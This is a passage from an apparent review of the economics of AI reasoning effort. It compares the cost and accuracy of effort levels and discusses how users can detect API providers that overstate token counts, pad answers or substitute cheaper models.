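| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.3 |
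| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 | 1.6 |

Wani and colleagues found that a task's type predicted the value of reasoning better than its difficulty did. Reasoning helped most where each step depended on the one before, as in competition mathematics. It helped less on questions that mainly required knowledge, since a model cannot work out a fact it never learned. A provider that used one effort level for all hard questions would therefore waste compute on some and could use too little on others.

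Results from narrower tests fit this pattern. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to pick the right meaning of a word in context. Going from low to xhigh effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%, while more effort raised the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's accuracy from 77.0% to 84.3%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), all the models did badly on visual tasks such as counting objects. GPT-5.5 cost nearly 100 times as much per item at xhigh as with no reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement, because the models failed to extract the right information from the image.

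*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for agents: more reasoning did not always raise Kimi K3's success rate across four benchmarks. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested a smaller change by running Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems with effort either set to high or left unset. Setting it to high added about a cent per call and raised the cost per correct answer from 7.7 to 8.7 cents.

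But extra test-time compute can still produce large gains. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when a higher effort setting used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown argued that performance depends more and more on test-time compute as models improve, and proposed that testers publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. A buyer who knows what a better answer is worth could also use these curves to see where extra compute stops being worth its price.

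### When the top setting is worth its price

That value can be estimated for programming. Sun and colleagues used DeepSWE to compare three ways of attempting a task, allowing a second attempt only if the first fails. The three options are low effort on both attempts, xhigh on both, or low on the first and xhigh on the second. The table gives success rates and average API costs per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
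|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

With GPT-5.6-sol, using xhigh instead of low for the second attempt costs about $12 for each additional task solved. Using xhigh for the first attempt as well costs about $73 for each further task solved. Sun and colleagues put the average wage of a US software developer at $71.20 an hour, so the most expensive approach pays for itself if each further task solved saves a developer a little over an hour.

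Starting at xhigh effort is wasteful on less valuable tasks. If a solved task is worth $20 and the API price is 25% above the generation cost, starting at low effort produces welfare of about $12.30 per task, while starting at xhigh produces about $11.10. A provider that always started at xhigh would therefore cause a price of anarchy of about 1.11. If a solved task were worth $140, starting at xhigh would be the best of the three options.

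The choice of model can matter more than the choice of effort. Two xhigh attempts with GPT-5.6-luna solve more tasks than two with Claude Sonnet 5 and cost about a fortieth as much. As in the simulated market, a user can lose a lot by picking the wrong provider, whatever compute level that provider uses.

These calculations leave out the time users spend waiting. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, counting the user's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour raised the average cost at xhigh effort from $1.24 to $4.62. That estimate assumes the user does nothing else while the model runs, so it is too high for someone who leaves an agent working in the background. For someone who has to wait, extra reasoning can cost more in lost time than in tokens, and the provider earns revenue from the extra tokens without bearing the cost of the lost time.

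## Whether users can tell what they are paying for

The simulated losses shrink when users choose carefully, but choosing carefully requires information that the bill doesn't include. An API customer receives an answer, a token count and a charge, but can't see whether the count is accurate, whether the tokens improved the answer, or whether the provider ran the advertised model. How much each of these unknowns matters depends on which account of the market is right.

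| View | Token count | Usefulness of the tokens | Identity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers oversupply compute | assumed honest | the source of the loss | assumed known |
| Informed users correct the problem | needed to compare prices | essential | essential |
| Providers put in too little effort | a poor guide to effort | hard to judge from one answer | central |
| Users should pay for measured results | irrelevant to the payment | measured through answer quality | irrelevant to the payment |

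In the two-provider example, the loss occurs even though the user already knows what every offer is worth, so better information does not always remove it. Better information helps most where users can choose the effort level themselves or switch to a good rival.

### False counts and a price per character

A provider can overstate a token count without changing the text, for example by reporting "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) shows that per-token pricing rewards this, and that the user cannot prove the overcharge or even notice it.

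Requiring providers to disclose more about how the model generated the text makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. Velasco and colleagues show that finding the most profitable false report that would not look suspicious is computationally hard. But a simulated provider could still overcharge substantially by using a simple shortcut, which cost less to run than the extra revenue it earned.

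They propose charging by the character. The incentive disappears only if a token costs the same as any shorter tokens that spell the same text, and a fixed price per character ensures this. Take the text "Tangier, Morocco", which has 16 characters including the space. At $40 per million tokens, the text costs 0.016 cents if the model used four tokens, and 0.024 cents if the provider falsely reports six. At $10 per million characters, it costs 0.016 cents either way, and the user can check the bill by counting characters.

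Charging by the character makes profit uneven across tokens, because a model does about as much computation to generate a short token as a long one. Suppose tokens cost $32 per million to generate and the provider charges $10 per million characters. A million commas would bring in $10 and lose money, while a million eight-character tokens would bring in $80. The provider can keep its average margin by setting the character price to its old token price divided by the average number of characters per token, which is four in this example.

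A price per character does not stop a provider from generating more text. Provider 1's high level produces more characters as well as more tokens, so it remains more profitable. Users also cannot count the characters in reasoning they are not allowed to see.

### Auditing the count

If providers keep charging by the token, an outside auditor can check their token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* describes a test for an auditor who knows the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses these probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, then subtracts the estimate from the reported count to get the difference, E.

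The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the score is multiplied by

1 + λE

where λ is a small positive number that sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. If the provider overstates its counts, the score tends to grow exponentially. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20. An honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged, however long the audit runs, because a score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever passing 20.

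For a small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If the provider added exactly one token to every answer and nothing else varied, the score would grow by 7% with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16. Real answers vary, which slows the growth, but the test still caught simulated cheats after fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers also audited each honest provider 150 times, and the test never flagged one.

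The 5% guarantee requires λ to be small enough that one unusually low count cannot make the score negative. The researchers chose λ using 400 honest answers per model. An auditor could do the same only with a trusted copy of the model, which anyone can get if the model is open. For a closed model, the provider or a regulator would have to grant access. The researchers point to a provision of the EU AI Act that already lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. An auditor can also run the test on old bills, and so could still catch a provider that stops cheating when an audit begins.

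Providers could instead supply evidence with every bill. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system in which the provider signs a receipt for each model call and an auditor matches the receipts to the charges. In tests with five models, serving a request with receipts took 54 to 66 milliseconds beyond the model's own processing, a small amount compared with the time a reasoning model takes to answer. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, even though all had valid signatures. The system's guarantee depends on the signed evidence being authentic.

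Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the auditor may have to rely on indirect evidence that the provider controls. *Token Inflation* (2026) points out that passing such an audit does not prove that the model generated the reported tokens.

### Answers made longer on purpose

Even a perfect token count would not reveal padding, because the model does generate the extra tokens. A provider can pad visible answers as well as hidden reasoning.

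In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four open models to test five ways a provider could lengthen answers. Each method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Many answers read unnaturally under the two most aggressive methods, but a judging model rated at least 83% of answers natural under the other three.

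Reporting a false token count costs a dishonest provider less than padding, because padding uses real computation. An audit that stops false counts but not padding could therefore push such a provider towards padding, which does more damage to welfare.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues base their test for padding on the fact that a model already pushed to write at length has little room to write more. The user sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request to lay out the reasoning step by step. Normally the request makes the answer much longer. A question scores one point if the answer grows by 60% or less and two points if it does not grow at all. The user adds up the three highest scores and treats a total of three or more as a warning.

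On the open models, the test detected padding 85% of the time, averaged over cases in which the provider padded from none to all of its answers. It almost never raised a false alarm when there were no hidden instructions. Adding the harmless instruction "You are a helpful assistant" increased the false alarm rate to 7.3% for one model, but the average across the four models stayed below 2%.

The researchers then tested 15 outside services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and seven triggered the warning. But the warnings were unevenly spread:

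| Advertised model | Services tested | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2 | 1 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 |

This pattern suggests that the newer models may instead respond differently to the request for more detail. The researchers set the 60% threshold using open models and did not compare the services with the same GPT models bought directly from OpenAI. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly three, which can happen if only three of the 20 answers fail to grow by more than 60%. The test also assumes that users can see every token they pay for, but the newer GPT models can produce hidden reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that the warnings do not prove deliberate padding. A customer could use the test to decide which services to examine more closely, but the results are not a good estimate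 of how common padding is.

### Which model ran

Token counts can also be accurate when a provider secretly runs a cheaper model. Under per-token billing, this is a more tempting way to reduce compute than shortening the reasoning, which would also reduce the amount billed.

Identifying a model from its answers is difficult. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that statistical tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model. Natural variation in how the same model runs complicates tests that use token probabilities. Harmless changes can also look like a substitution. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried an existing test that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted local copy, the "helpful assistant" instruction alone caused false alarms 37% of the time.

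Some evidence suggests that substitution happens, at least among resellers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite audits of commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. Those audits found undisclosed substitutions and bills that deviated by up to 62.8%. The audits do not show that large developers do the same on their own APIs, where they have more reputation to lose. Specialized hardware that certifies which program it is running would give firmer proof, but the provider would have to install it.

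### Keeping dishonest providers in line

Cao and colleagues take a different approach and assume that providers will cheat whenever it pays. Their providers can secretly use cheaper models and overstate token counts. The user cannot see either, but can score each answer and decide who gets the next query. The rules, which the user announces in advance, have four stages:

1. The user sends a batch of test queries to every provider and measures the average value of the answers after paying for them.
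2. The provider with the best result gets most of the remaining queries. It must keep the user's average value close to what the second-best provider offered in the tests, or the user stops sending it queries.
3. Each provider gets another batch of queries without any checks, except that the winner loses its batch if it failed in the second stage.
4. Each provider gets more unchecked queries, and those that did better in the tests get more of them.

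The theoretical model assumes that providers will cheat on the unchecked queries by using the cheapest language model and running up the largest possible bill. The chance to do this is their reward for good behavior earlier. Without it, a provider might do better by manipulating the tests, and the winner would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

Each test batch has T^(2ε) queries, where T is the total number of queries and ε is a number between 0 and 0.5 that the user picks. Cao and colleagues simulated three providers with a million queries and an ε of 0.3, which makes each batch about 4,000 queries. The tests then use about 12,000 queries and the unchecked stages use at least 48,000, which together make up at least 6% of the total. With only 10,000 queries, the same rules would use at least 38%. The method therefore suits a large company or a platform that pools many customers'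 queries.

Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how cost affects quality, following these incentives is close to the best a provider can do, whatever its rivals do. The user then gets nearly the value the second-best provider would offer if it were honest. They also prove that no set of rules with such a near-best strategy can guarantee the user any fixed fraction of the gap between the best and second-best providers on top of that value. To make the best provider reveal how good it is, the user would have to promise it more queries than there are.

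In the simulation, the best provider gave the user about 24% less value when it followed its most profitable strategy than when it was fully honest. In the auction described earlier, the user also ends up with the value of the second-best offer, but the winner takes its advantage as an open payment. Here, the provider takes that advantage by overstating its bill or running a weaker model. Running a weaker model can also reduce welfare.

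The rules also work only if providers know how good their models are and the two best providers don't collude. The user must be honest and able to score every answer, and for many tasks scoring is the hardest requirement to meet.

### What it costs to measure quality

Even if the provider reports the token count accurately and runs the model the user paid for, the user can't tell from the count whether the reasoning was worth its price. To find out, the user has to compare answers at several effort levels on their own task, and detecting small differences takes many answers.

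Suppose a model is right 88% of the time at medium effort and 90% at high effort. With 100 answers at each level, high effort would fail to score better about 37% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, the user needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02²

or about 3,800 answers at each level. If answers cost 4 cents at medium effort and 6 cents at high effort, the test costs about $380. If a percentage point is worth two cents, high effort is the better choice by two cents per query, so the user would need 19,000 later queries to recover the cost.

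Even this test can only show whether high effort improves accuracy, not whether the improvement is worth the price. High effort costs two cents more, so it has to add at least one point of accuracy to be worth buying. Distinguishing a two-point gain from a one-point gain takes about 15,300 answers at each effort level, four times as many as distinguishing a two-point gain from no gain.

Asking the same questions at both effort levels helps because neither level can get easier questions by chance. Suppose high effort turns 5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. The user can then detect the two-point gain in accuracy with about 1,560 questions, for $156. But if a person has to grade the answers, at one minute each and the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, grading costs over $1,700.

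A customer with 1,000 queries has only $20 at stake in this choice, so running any of these tests would cost more than it is worth. Such customers may choose badly as a result.

This gives a concrete meaning to user rationality, β, which had a large effect on welfare in the simulated markets. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that a low β can describe users who have only noisy estimates of what each provider offers. Suppose a user scores n answers from each of two providers that are right about 90% of the time, and then picks the one that seems to offer more value. If a right answer is worth w dollars, the user's mistakes are about as common as under the softmax rule with

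β ≈ 4.1 × √n / w

In the simulated market for school mathematics, a right answer appears to be worth 0.8 cents, which gives the following:

| Answers scored from each provider | Equivalent β |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 38,000 | 100,000 |

The main simulations, with a β of 1,000, therefore model users who have tried each provider about four times. A β of 100,000, which removed most of the loss in that market, would take more testing than almost any customer would do alone. Because β rises with the square root of n, a tenfold increase in β takes a hundred times as many answers.

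Under the formula, β also depends on how much a right answer is worth, so it is not a fixed trait of users. If a right answer is worth $2.00, four trials correspond to a β of only about 4, because the same error in measured accuracy then amounts to much more money.

### Whether published tests narrow the gap

A benchmark that scores 1,000 answers from each model can inform every customer at once, so they don't each have to run their own tests. In the mathematics market, such a benchmark would be equivalent to a β of about 16,000 for each customer. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite several proposals to include the cost of test-time compute when evaluating and ranking models. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize already publish costs alongside scores at different effort levels.

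However, adding benchmark questions reduces only the random error. If a customer's task differs from the benchmark, a setting that adds two points on the benchmark may add nothing on the task, and more questions would not reveal this. Customers who rely on the same benchmark will also make the same mistake, whereas the softmax rule assumes that their mistakes are independent. A flawed benchmark could therefore lead most of a market to choose the wrong provider. A score measured on a developer's own API also does not show what a reseller delivers under the same model name.

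Routing platforms could help with some of these problems because they see what real customers ask and pay. OpenRouter reports handling 25 trillion tokens a week for more than eight million developers, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues. A platform of that size could quickly collect thousands of comparable requests, but it could calculate only the cost of an attempt from prices and token counts. To report the cost of a successful task, it would also need to know which answers were right, from automatic tests or customers willing to report their results.

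For now, published figures are most useful for ruling out poor choices. A customer who uses them to narrow ten combinations of model and effort level to two can spend the whole testing budget on those two and get five times as many answers from each.
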